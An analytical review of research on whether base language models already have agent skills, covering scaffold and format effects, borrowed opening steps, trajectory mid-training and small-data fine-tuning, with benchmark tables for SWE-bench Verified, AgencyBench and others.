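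The scaffold can also give two hints. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission with a message that at least one file must be edited. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the scaffold blocks the repeated action and returns a suggestion to try a different approach. Each hint appears only once, and making the same mistake again ends the run. The hints contain no advice about the task, but they do more than correct formatting, because part of an agent's job is to recognize when it is stuck, and the scaffold detects this for the model the first time. Qin and colleagues tested the effect of the format and of the three borrowed steps, but not of the hints, so it is unknown how much the hints contributed to the scores.

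### Scores with frozen weights

The six base models each made eight attempts at every task, with up to 30 steps per attempt. Qin and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified in adapted versions of two existing scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They also used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs, and BrowseComp-Plus, which consists of research questions that require repeated searching. The table gives pass@1, then pass@8, in percent.

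| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 / 24.2 | 4.0 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 20.2 | 17.4 / 32.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.1 / 23.0 | 4.7 / 18.2 | 12.5 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 30.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 / 41.4 | 19.7 / 44.8 | 16.0 / 33.7 | 23.3 / 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 55.4 | 19.8 / 30.3 | 20.5 / 34.9 |
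| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 / 56.2 | 39.2 / 61.8 | 26.7 / 44.9 | 26.3 / 43.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 / 59.4 | 37.5 / 60.8 | 25.8 / 41.6 | 29.4 / 46.5 |

All the models scored above zero, but their scores differed greatly. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved about 171 of the 500 tasks in an average run. It solved 67 tasks in all eight runs, solved another 214 in only some runs, and never solved the other 219. Its ability to solve those 214 seems to be present but unreliable. The older Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved about 37 tasks per run and 121 at least once, but none in all eight runs. Its successes were also concentrated on a minority of tasks. If it had had the same 7.4% chance of solving every task in each run, it would have solved about 46% of them at least once in eight runs, but it solved 24.2%.

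The scaffold still mattered after the adaptation. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B-Base's score by 11 points and increased the number of tasks it solved every time from 16 to 51. The same switch lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base's score from 7.4% to 4.0%. Each figure in the table is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and the best scaffold for one model may work poorly for another.

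### What the format is worth

To isolate the effect of format, Qin and colleagues randomly selected 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran two of the base models on them in four notations, three times each.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 30.0 |
| Markdown | 21.7 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 47.0 |
| XML | 27.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
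| Markdown with XML | 33.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 |

The same Qwen weights succeeded in 13 of 300 attempts in JSON and in 99 of 300 in Markdown with XML. Only the notation changed, which makes this the clearest evidence so far for the interface explanation. Qin and colleagues suggest that a rigid structure covering the whole interaction is hard for base models. Code makes it harder still, because a program inside a JSON string needs a backslash before every double quotation mark.

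A researcher who used only JSON would have learned fairly little from repeated sampling. The 13 successes fell on 13 different tasks, so pass@3 was 13%, still far below the single-attempt success rate in the better format. This is consistent with the model being able to solve many of these tasks but seldom getting through a run without a damaging format error.

Choosing the best of four formats on a small sample can inflate the winner's score. Any inflation here must be small, because the Qwen model scored 34.2% on all 500 tasks, slightly above its 33.0% on the sample. The experiment is also limited because both models were strong. Nobody has reported how much the format changes the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base or Gemma 4.

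Many failures remained that no change of notation would fix. In the 300 attempts with the best format, the Qwen model produced a wrong patch 128 times and no patch 73 times. Qin and colleagues read some of the failures and found edits in the wrong part of the program, fixes that covered only some of the required behaviour, and unnecessarily broad changes. MiMo ended with no patch 101 times, often after long or repetitive exploration, but 63% of the patches it produced were correct, compared with 44% for Qwen.

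### Do the borrowed steps give away the answer?

The three opening steps come from a more capable agent working on the same task the base model has to solve. Qin and colleagues describe them as a demonstration of the format, but accept that they may also offer some guidance, for instance by showing the repository's layout or opening a relevant file. When they tried more than three steps, some of the borrowed steps included parts of the correct fix. If the more capable agent writes the fix soon after step three, it may well have found the right file by step three.

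They ran the 100 tasks again with shorter openings. On a single attempt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 24.0% with no borrowed steps, 27.7% with one, and 33.0% with three. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 28.0%, 32.0%, and 42.0%. Guidance and demonstration of the format together added 9 points for Qwen and 14 for MiMo, and the guidance alone is very unlikely to have added more. Both models achieved most of their success without any borrowed steps. Yu and colleagues measured 20.2% for the same Qwen model with a different set-up and no borrowed steps, which is reassuringly close to 24.0%.

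Qin and colleagues also replaced the openings with new ones from another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and scores rose or fell by at most three points. The results therefore don't depend on a lucky set of openings. It is still unclear how much the openings guide the models toward a solution, because an instruction-tuned model again wrote each one for the specific task. Three steps from an unrelated task would show the format without revealing anything about the solution, so testing with them would separate the two effects. This test matters most for the weaker models, which Qin and colleagues did not run without an opening. The 7% scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Gemma 4 could depend entirely on the borrowed steps.

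Yu and colleagues took successful runs by leading models, replayed each one to just before the edit that first made the tests pass, and let a base model continue for at most three steps. On 98 such openings from SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base found a working fix within eight attempts in 68% of cases, and within 32 attempts in 84%. It could therefore write most of these repairs, although it had scored 0.0% when it started from the task statement. It may have failed there at finding the fault, or only at starting a well-formed run. The openings can help with both, since they show where to look and how to write an action. The help with format may be slight, though, because Yu and colleagues note that in SWE-bench Verified runs that edit often comes early, before the model has seen many formatted tool calls.

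### Comparison with the finished models

Post-training is the chat training, and usually agent training, that developers give a base model before release. Qin and colleagues compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The base models ran under ASAP and the post-trained ones in the original SWE-agent scaffold, so the differences below reflect both the training and the change of protocol. All figures are percentages.

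| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task (pass@1) | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Makes a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Runs tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Edits again after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submits its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
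| Ends with no patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models already edited code and ran tests in most attempts, but they did much worse later in a run. After a failed test, they made another valid edit less than a third of the time, about half as often as the post-trained models, and they rarely declared themselves finished. Both base models solved more tasks than they submitted, so the scaffold evidently graded whatever changes were in the repository when a run ended. If only submitted work had counted, Qwen would have scored at most 20.6% instead of 34.2%, and MiMo at most 26.8% instead of 37.7%.

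Failure to submit is an interface error. Revising after a failed test is closer to the ability, discussed earlier, to find one's own mistake from feedback. The base models already did this in roughly three cases out of ten, so the doubling after post-training looks more like improved reliability than a new skill. However, the base and post-trained models were not responding to the same failed tests. A weaker model may make worse mistakes, which any agent would find harder to fix.

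The gap in overall scores is hard to interpret because the two protocols favour different sides. The base models had three borrowed steps and two possible hints, which makes the effect of post-training look smaller. The scaffold may also have suited the post-trained Qwen badly. The model submitted in only about half its runs, and Yu and colleagues list a published score of 69.2% for it, 20 points higher than Qin and colleagues measured. The frozen base Qwen reached half of the published score, or two thirds of the measured one. The frozen base MiMo reached half of its finished model's score.

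A second comparison, in the appendix of the ASAP paper, says more about what training adds. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them in SWE-agent. The two Qwen3.5 models hardly improved on their frozen scores, going from 34.2% to 37.5% and from 21.9% to 24.6%. For these models, a change of format and a little help had already brought out nearly as much as this round of fine-tuning did. (The recipe was deliberately light. After fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens, Yu and colleagues got 61.2% from the larger model.)

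The two weakest models gained far more. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 7.4% to 19.6% and Gemma 4 from 7.1% to 18.7%. After fine-tuning, each model solved about 32% of the tasks within three attempts, whereas with frozen weights they had solved 24% and 23% within eight. The improvement therefore cannot come only from greater reliability on tasks they could already solve within eight attempts. Either these models learned something from the examples, or ASAP had left more of their ability hidden than it did for the Qwen3.5 models.

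### What the base models had already seen

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base are similar in size, but the newer model solved more than four times as many tasks per attempt with the same scaffold and under otherwise identical conditions. The difference must therefore come from pre-training. Yu and colleagues suspect that the newer model had become familiar with agent-style text. They point out that it was the only one of their six base models to solve anything from a cold start, although three of the other five had finished versions that scored higher.

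Like ROME, Yandex's model was trained on agent trajectories during pre-training, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that these trajectories improved agent scores after fine-tuning. A base model of this kind has had no post-training, but it has had agent training in the broad sense. ASAP can therefore show that a skill exists without post-training, but not that the skill came from ordinary text.

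The models may also have seen the answers in pre-training, because SWE-bench Verified draws on public repositories that contain the real fixes. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 runs for attempts to look things up online and found 144, of which 17 seemed to be aimed at finding a reference solution. So the models did not copy fixes from the internet during the test, but searching their commands cannot show what they remembered from pre-training.

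PaLM's results on ALFWorld are less open to this doubt. Google trained PaLM before records of language models working as agents were common, so its success rates of 57% to 71% probably came from ordinary text and the two examples in the prompt. But ALFWorld is a small world with a few types of chore, so success there is little evidence that a model can repair a large program. Testing that requires a base model whose training data the researchers know. Qin and colleagues had their own, and it solved some SWE-bench tasks before its pre-training included any trajectories and many more afterwards.

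## Which part of pre-training do agent skills come from?

Qin and colleagues saved copies of their base model at nine points during pre-training and ran each copy as an agent. Because they had built the model, they knew when they had added each kind of data.

### One model at five stages

The model had 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Stage 1 was general pre-training. Stage 2 used a higher-quality mixture that included question-and-answer and instruction data. Trajectories first appeared in stage 3. Each saved copy attempted each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times under ASAP, with the same borrowed opening steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved per attempt and the context length, which is the amount of text the model reads at once during training.

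| End of stage | Data | Context (tokens) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Questions and answers, instructions | 8,000 | 10.2 |
| 3 | First trajectories | 32,000 | 27.3 |
| 4 | More trajectories | 128,000 | 30.0 |
| 5 | More trajectories | 256,000 | 30.7 |

Stage 2 almost eliminated format errors. The share of turns the scaffold could parse rose from 88.8% to 99.4%, and the share of tool calls that were valid rose from 79.8% to 97.1%. But only 36.3% of runs ended with a patch that could be applied, and only 10.2% solved the task. If the model had already had the skill and bad formatting had kept it from showing, most of that skill should have appeared at this stage. Instead, the big jump came in the next stage, when the format had little room left to improve.

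Interface errors also include stopping at the wrong moment, and stage 3 did reduce these. Repeated commands and abnormal endings became much less common, and the share of runs with an applicable patch rose to 63.9%. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixes that the model could already write but had not reached before. The share of applicable patches that solved the task also rose, from about 28% at the end of stage 2 to about 43% at the end of stage 3. If the model had only produced more patches of the old quality, it would have solved about 18% of the tasks, so slightly more than half of the gain depended on better patches. Greater reliability doesn't explain the whole gain, because the scores also rose when Qin and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

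The model still solved one task in ten, a third of its final score, before anyone had deliberately trained it on trajectories. General pre-training was also still improving its agent skills late in stage 1. Over the last third of that stage, its agent score rose by 2.2 points, while its average on conventional tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code rose by only 0.25. Ordinary text evidently teaches something that an agent can use, although the borrowed steps may have contributed to these early successes.

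### Trajectories or longer context?

Stage 3 also quadrupled the context length, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The stage 2 model had trained on stretches of 8,000 tokens, while a single tool output in the test could be far longer, at up to 100,000 characters. Qin and colleagues used a mathematical adjustment to extend the model's context for the test, but it may still have handled long runs poorly. Later extensions to 128,000 and 256,000 tokens coincided with gains of only 2.7 and 0.7 points, but the first extension could have mattered much more if the stage 2 model couldn't process its full log.

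In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to separating them. They started with a base model trained on 8,000-token stretches and trained two versions of it on 100 billion more tokens each, with a context of 256,000 tokens. One version trained on a mixture of software data and agent trajectories. The other trained on the mixture without the trajectories, which left material such as whole code repositories, build logs and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). They then fine-tuned both versions and the original model on the same 100 billion tokens of mainly agent data.

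| Before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Mid-training without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Mid-training with trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Long context and natural software data raised each SWE-bench score by about a point but lowered the Terminal-Bench score, which Singhal and colleagues consider noisier. Including trajectories added another 3.0, 2.5 and 6.6 points. Both mid-trained versions had the same context length, so these differences must come from the data.

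They are also much smaller than the 17 points that Qin and colleagues saw at stage 3, probably because Qin and colleagues tested the model with no fine-tuning, while Singhal and colleagues tested after a great deal of it. By then, even the model that had skipped mid-training had reached 59.7%, apparently because it had learned from fine-tuning most of what it would have learned earlier from trajectories.

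*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a report on mid-training for software engineering, gives scores from before and after fine-tuning. A 72-billion-parameter model mid-trained on trajectories alone scored 47.1% without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, adding trajectories to the mid-training mixture raised the score by only 1.3 points, from 56.5% to 57.8%. Using trajectories before rather than after the official end of pre-training can therefore change the base model's score a great deal but the finished model's score very little.

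The effects of trajectories and of long context may also be hard to separate because a trajectory is itself a long document whose later parts depend on earlier ones. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned trajectories into reading exercises that required the model to find one passage in a long record, combine evidence from different turns, or work out what a file contained after a series of edits. They trained separate copies of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on each kind of exercise and then fine-tuned them. On all 12 agent tests, each version beat a model that had only been fine-tuned. With the same training budget, a mixture of the three kinds also did better than mixtures containing raw trajectories.

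So trajectories may help partly by giving the model practice in following a long record, not only by showing it what a good agent does next. Peng and colleagues also compared four differently trained versions and found that ranking them by their gains on a long-context test gave the same order as ranking them by their gains on a Chinese web-search test. With only four versions, though, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24.

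### Comparisons between developers

Few developers release copies of a model from different stages of pre-training, so researchers often compare base models from different companies instead. *APTBench*, from October 2025, does this with 5,982 questions, most of which come with three worked examples. In many of the questions, the model reads a task and a successful run cut off partway, then chooses the next plan from several options. In the bug-fixing questions, the wrong options are plans from later in the same run, so they are sensible but premature. In the web-research questions, another language model writes the wrong options, such as repeating a search whose answer is already known. In other questions, the model writes the next command, which must match the original exactly, or performs one small part of the work, such as finding the faulty lines in a file.

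This format avoids the scaffold, but it also removes much of what makes agent work difficult, because the model reads other agents' successful runs and never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The format can also produce misleading zeros. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 0.0% when asked to write the next command in bug-fixing runs, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27.0% and no other model scored below 11%. Yet under ASAP, the GLM-4.5 base model repaired 16% of real bugs on a single attempt, so it can write commands.

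*APTBench* also compares published scores for six models whose base versions scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU. After post-training, their scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by about 30 points. A high MMLU score is therefore a weak predictor of how good an agent the finished model will be. But the comparison cannot show where the gap came from, since differences in post-training alone could account for it.

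Comparing base models of similar size is more relevant to pre-training. On the software questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8% and SmolLM3-3B 24.3%. Among models with a little over 100 billion weights, GLM-4.5-Air averaged 41.9% and Llama 4 Scout 34.9%. *APTBench* attributes such gaps primarily to whether developers had prepared their pre-training data with agents in mind. But developers also differ in how much text they use, how they filter it and how much of it is code, and comparing models from different companies can't control for these differences.

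The detailed scores don't fit the explanation well. Nearly all of Qwen3-4B's lead over SmolLM3-3B comes from questions about installing software, where it averaged 55% to SmolLM3-3B's 22%. On the bug-fixing questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 29% and SmolLM3-3B averaged 26%. The installation questions draw on instructions and discussions that people wrote for software projects, not on agents' runs.

GLM-4.5-Air provides a better test, because the GLM-4.5 models had synthetic agent trajectories in their mid-training, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*. But GLM-4.5-Air did worse than Llama 4 Scout on questions made from agents' bug-fixing runs, where its lead should have been clearest if those trajectories explained it. It chose the right next plan 39.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for Llama 4 Scout, and wrote the right next command 27.0% of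 the time, compared with 28.6%. These questions are among the longest in the benchmark, so GLM-4.5-Air may have had trouble with their length. Even so, the comparison gives little evidence that agent data made the difference. The five-stage study is stronger evidence, because it follows one model from one developer.

Comparisons within a model family can at least test whether size alone is enough. In *APTBench*, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 30 billion weights averaged 24.3%, 38.8%, 41.6% and 41.6% on the software questions, so extra size stopped helping fairly early. (The 30-billion model uses only 3 billion weights at a time, which may partly explain this.)

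In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind AgentBench, reported something similar for agents at work. They gave each model a database and the identifier of a patient, a company or a person with a wearable sensor, but asked no question. The model explored with SQL and Python, decided when to stop, and was scored on the share of checklist facts that its findings supported.

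Among the Qwen2.5 models, which had no explicit agent-oriented training, a tenfold increase in size improved accuracy by less than 3%. Versions with a longer context didn't score consistently better or explore for more rounds. Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next models with only 3 or 4 billion active weights explored for longer in two of the three databases. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an emphasis on reasoning and agent ability throughout training. Pre-training and post-training both changed between these generations, so the results don't establish which was responsible. They are evidence against the idea that a model trained on ordinary text will start to explore by itself once it is large enough, at least over the range of sizes tested.

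### The case for teaching agents earlier

Su and colleagues at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had already proposed in September 2025 that developers teach agent behaviour before post-training. They called this extra stage agentic continual pre-training and the resulting model AgentFounder. They argued that general-purpose base models lack the foundations for agent work, so post-training has to teach the skills while also making the model match expert demonstrations, and that these two aims interfere with each other. This argument is a form of the acquisition account.

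Such a stage needs hundreds of billions of tokens, and collecting that many from real runs would be expensive because every search costs money. Su and colleagues therefore generated most of the agent behaviour without running any tools. They took facts from web pages, old search results and discarded trajectories, and grouped them by the person, place or thing they were about. A language model then combined several facts into one difficult question. For example, it turned three news items about Paris (on museum visitors, a bedbug outbreak and aircraft orders at an air show) into a roundabout question whose answer was the airline Riyadh Air.

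For each question, a model wrote a plan and the first tool call, but the call was never executed. Another model was told which facts the question required and rejected plans unlikely to find them. This filtering raised the share of sound examples from 50% to 82%. In a second set of examples, a model broke the question into parts, guessed the answers, and then corrected its reasoning once it received the relevant facts.

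Su and colleagues also reused real trajectories, including failed ones. They had a language model write alternative actions for each step, then shuffled these with the action the agent had taken. The training text listed the options, the agent's choice and its real result, and ended with whether the run had succeeded. They wanted to teach the model to choose between actions, since a plain record shows only the action taken at each step.

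Su and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which was later one of the weaker models in the ASAP tests. They trained it on about 200 billion tokens with a context length of 32,000 tokens, then on 100 billion with a context length of 128,000. To measure the effect of this extra pre-training, they fine-tuned both the resulting model and the original base model on three datasets. The table gives scores without and with the extra pre-training, in percent. BrowseComp and GAIA require web research, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

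| Fine-tuning data | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 29.8 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
| Set B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| Set C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 44.3 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

All twelve scores rose, by about six points on average, though the smallest GAIA gain amounts to one question out of 103. The original base model received no extra pre-training, so some of the gain could come from 300 billion more tokens of training, newer facts or a longer context. In a smaller experiment with 50 billion tokens, Su and colleagues kept the amount of training the same and changed how they handled long examples. After fine-tuning, the model scored 31.4% on English BrowseComp if they had cut the long examples short, and 35.5% if they had saved them for a second stage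 with a longer context. Without any extra pre-training it had scored 26.9%, so nearly half of the total gain appeared only when the model trained on the long examples in full.

Fine-tuning can also teach a great deal by itself. A released Qwen3 model of the same size, tested with the same kinds of tools, scored 0.5% on English BrowseComp. The plain base model, with no agent-specific pre-training from Su and colleagues, scored between 24.5% and 28.6% after fine-tuning on one of their three datasets. Adding pre-training on agent data raised scores further, but fine-tuning produced most of the gain, even if post-training does suffer from having to teach skills and behaviour together.

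Su and colleagues also cite the training loss as evidence. After 1,340 steps of fine-tuning on set A, the loss was 0.866 for the original model and 0.795 for the version with the most agent pre-training. Assuming the usual units, the typical probability of the correct next token was about 42% for the original and 45% for the other version. They took the lower loss to mean that agent pre-training had already taught the model the basic abilities, which made the agent tasks easier to learn.

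A lower loss on similar data is, by itself, weak evidence that the extra pre-training improved agent skills. That pre-training included discarded trajectories from earlier rounds of post-training and a large amount of model-written planning and reasoning. A model trained on this text would be better at predicting the wording of such text even if it had become no better at deciding what to search for.

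Singhal and colleagues tried a related measure, how well a model predicts held-out agent runs. It improved with mid-training but did not track results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide their decisions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line agents, still uses prediction of held-out runs as one training signal, alongside tests of individual abilities. For AgentFounder, the benchmark scores are much better evidence than the loss.

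### What a recent base model contains

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues trained AgentLM on 1,866 trajectories. The mid-training data that Singhal and colleagues described in October 2026 contains more than a million trajectories, with about 30 million tool calls. In their longest run, trajectories made up 10% of the mixture, or about 50 billion tokens. The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, and Singhal and colleagues formatted them in the finished model's chat template. This means the base model has already been trained on tool calls and chat-style turns before post-training begins, so testing it, even through a tidy interface, no longer shows what it could learn from ordinary text.

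Other recent reports describe similar amounts of mid-training data. For *IQuest-Q1*, the developers ran an agent on more than a million task instances and kept the valid, complete runs for mid-training. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that 340 billion tokens of agent-oriented mid-training improved a small model's agent performance by more than 6%. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 had about 1.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, according to Singhal and colleagues' summary. Of these, 160 billion came from about ten million software issues paired with the code changes that addressed them.

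An issue paired with its fix contains the problem and the solution but usually leaves out the searching, the failed tests and the second attempts, so it is not a trajectory. It can still be very useful to an agent. In *daVinci-Dev*, adding pull-request data to trajectories raised the 72-billion-weight model's score by 7.7 points before any fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the trajectories teach a model how to interact with its environment, while the pull requests supply the knowledge needed to change code. Most of that knowledge comes from work people did for their own reasons, so pull-request data lies somewhere between ordinary text and agent training data.

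The activation account was originally about models like Llama 2, whose developers had not deliberately trained them as agents. Base models from the past year or so can seldom be used to test it, because most were probably trained on some agent data, and it is safer to assume so unless the developer says otherwise. A fair test needs a copy of the model saved before it was trained on agent trajectories. The stage 2 model is the clearest recent example, and it solved one task in ten.

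## What does it show that little training is enough?

Another way to test the activation account is to measure how much agent training a model needs. Some researchers reason that a few examples cannot teach a complex skill, so if a model improves a great deal after training on only a few, it must already have had most of the skill. Zeng and colleagues used 1,866 trajectories, few enough to prompt this argument, and later work has cut the number to 78.

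The argument began with chat models. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when talking to people. The paper called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good chat model. The LIMA dataset had 1,000 examples, with questions on many subjects and answers in one consistent style.

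The hypothesis works less well for skills than for style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared copies of Llama 3 8B trained on 1,000 examples each, either from the LIMA set or from a single task, such as mathematics problems. The copies trained on a task's own examples did far better at that task. If the model had lacked only a conversational style, the LIMA examples should have worked about as well. Worked solutions have a style too, though, so some of the advantage could still come from format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also attributes much of the gap between base and chat models to style, but suggests that reasoning may be less superficial.

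### 491 trajectories for a coding model

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on software agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They built 2,438 repair tasks from 11 Python repositories, none of them used in SWE-bench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted some of the tasks, and the researchers kept 491 successful trajectories, which averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on these trajectories. It is a chat model specialised in code, although the paper calls it a "pre-trained base model".

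The 32-billion-weight version rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that are more self-contained. The same model scores 9.0% on the public leaderboard with another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so the low starting score was not specific to OpenHands, the scaffold used in these tests.

Before training, the model got stuck in 29.4% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, repeating one action three times in a row. Breaking these loops is not enough to explain the improvement. If every stuck run had instead succeeded as often as the others, the score would have reached 9.9% at most. On SWE-bench Lite, the share of stuck runs rose by 1.5 points while the score went up fivefold. After training, the models also finished fewer runs without editing any code, which Pan and colleagues think gave them more chances to fix something. This change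 could reflect better use of the interface or greater skill.

The score was still climbing at 491 trajectories, when the researchers' computing budget ran out. If the model had only needed to learn a format, the score should have made most of its gain early and then levelled off. A steady climb fits better with the model becoming more reliable or acquiring new abilities. Later projects used more data. *R2E-Gym* (2025), for example, used 3,321 successful trajectories to train models from the same family.

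Pan and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned 32B model on its own successful runs, and this did not help. If the model had mainly needed practice at what it could already do, this training should have helped. But the result is only weak evidence that the model needed to learn new abilities, because a similar method did work in a second scaffold, which leads the model through fixed stages of the repair. Scores on SWE-bench Lite reached 19.7% with that scaffold.

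### 78 trajectories for a model that was already an agent

In *LIMI* (September 2025), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues reported a much larger gain from much less data. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion weights, on 78 trajectories, and its score on the AgencyBench benchmark rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. They concluded that machine autonomy "emerges not from data abundance but from strategic curation".

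The 78 samples average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000. Together they contain about 3.3 million tokens, roughly a third as many as the 491 SWE-Gym trajectories. Sixty began as requests from the real work of developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the requests for the other 18 from code changes in popular repositories. Four doctoral students then worked through each request with GPT-5 until they had completed it. One session can include dozens of decisions, corrections and recoveries, so the number of samples is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them.

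The choice of starting model matters even more. GLM-4.5's mid-training included synthetic agent trajectories, and Xiao and colleagues list it among models designed for agent work, with a 90.6% success rate in calling tools. It scored 45.1% on the benchmark before the extra training. The experiment therefore shows that a capable agent can improve a lot at one kind of work with a little more training, but not that a model trained only on ordinary text has unused agent skills. It also can't explain why some models start at zero.

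The evidence that less data is better comes from training GLM-4.5 on three other datasets.

| Agent data added to GLM-4.5 | Samples | AgencyBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 |
| Web-agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| Code-agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 |

Two of the three alternatives made the model worse, and the smallest of them did the most damage, so a small dataset is no advantage in itself. These sets also differ from LIMI's in their tasks and in how their makers collected them. To test the effect of quantity, one would have to train on different amounts of the same kind of data. (The "53.7% improvement" over the 10,000-sample model in the abstract is relative. The difference is 25.7 percentage points.)

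The LIMI data also matched the test unusually closely. The students recorded their sessions in SII CLI, a command-line scaffold, and the models used the same scaffold for AgencyBench. The paper lists both the scaffold and the benchmark among its open-source releases, so they probably come from the same group. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is to build a browser version of the board game Gomoku in stages, ending with a strong computer opponent. The paper's example of a user request asks for almost exactly that. If this request was among the 78 training examples, the model was trained on a task nearly the same as one of the ten in the test.

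Results on other benchmarks suggest that some of the gain came from getting used to the scaffold. Xiao and colleagues tested the models on tool use, coding and scientific computing, inside and outside the SII CLI scaffold. Averaged over the seven scores, GLM-4.5 got 48.7% outside the scaffold and only 42.1% inside it, so working in SII CLI evidently made the starting model worse at things it could do. After training on the 78 sessions, the average rose by 3.4 points inside the scaffold and about one point outside it. (The paper reports a rise from 43.0% to 57.2% inside, but those averages include the AgencyBench scores, and the figures in its table give 54.0%, not 57.2%.) The 28-point gain on AgencyBench is far too big to attribute with confidence to familiarity with the scaffold, but the broader improvement in ability looks modest.

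### Choosing the useful parts of a trajectory

A team at Huawei tried the same idea on software repair in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026). They claim that a few good trajectories can bring out agent abilities, but only if the model has already learned to understand code and use tools.

The team turned real GitHub issues into tasks that a program could check, had several agents attempt them, and filtered the resulting runs. They first used a simple statistical model to estimate each run's chance of success from features such as the number of lines changed, the share of tool calls that worked and the number of attempts to recover from an error, and discarded runs with low estimates. A language model then read the remaining runs in pieces, carrying a summary from one piece to the next, and scored each stretch of work from 1 to 10. The team computed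 the training loss only on agent-written tokens that the filter had marked as valuable. The filtering left 752 samples for Python.

The team tested four released models on SWE-bench Verified and averaged the results over three runs. For comparison, they also trained each model on successful runs without applying the special filter.

| Starting model | Weights (billions) | Before | Successful runs | Filtered data |
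|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | 30 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |

The smallest model gained by far the most, and the two largest barely moved. The team suspects that the strongest models are close to the limit of what this benchmark can measure. With nothing below 30 billion weights, the experiment leaves open whether small models would benefit. (In AgentTuning, trajectories did little for the 7B and 13B models on unfamiliar tasks.)

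Part of the 30B model's gain came from using its interface better. After training, it wrote runnable commands much more often and was more likely to finish and submit its work. But ordinary successful runs also contain runnable commands and submissions, and training on them produced less than half of the gain. That the choice of examples mattered so much suggests they did more than switch on a finished skill, although unfiltered runs may also pass on bad habits. The later experiment also began with a much better agent. The 30B model scored 26.6% before this training, while Qwen2.5-Coder reached 20.6% after training on SWE-Gym's 491 trajectories.

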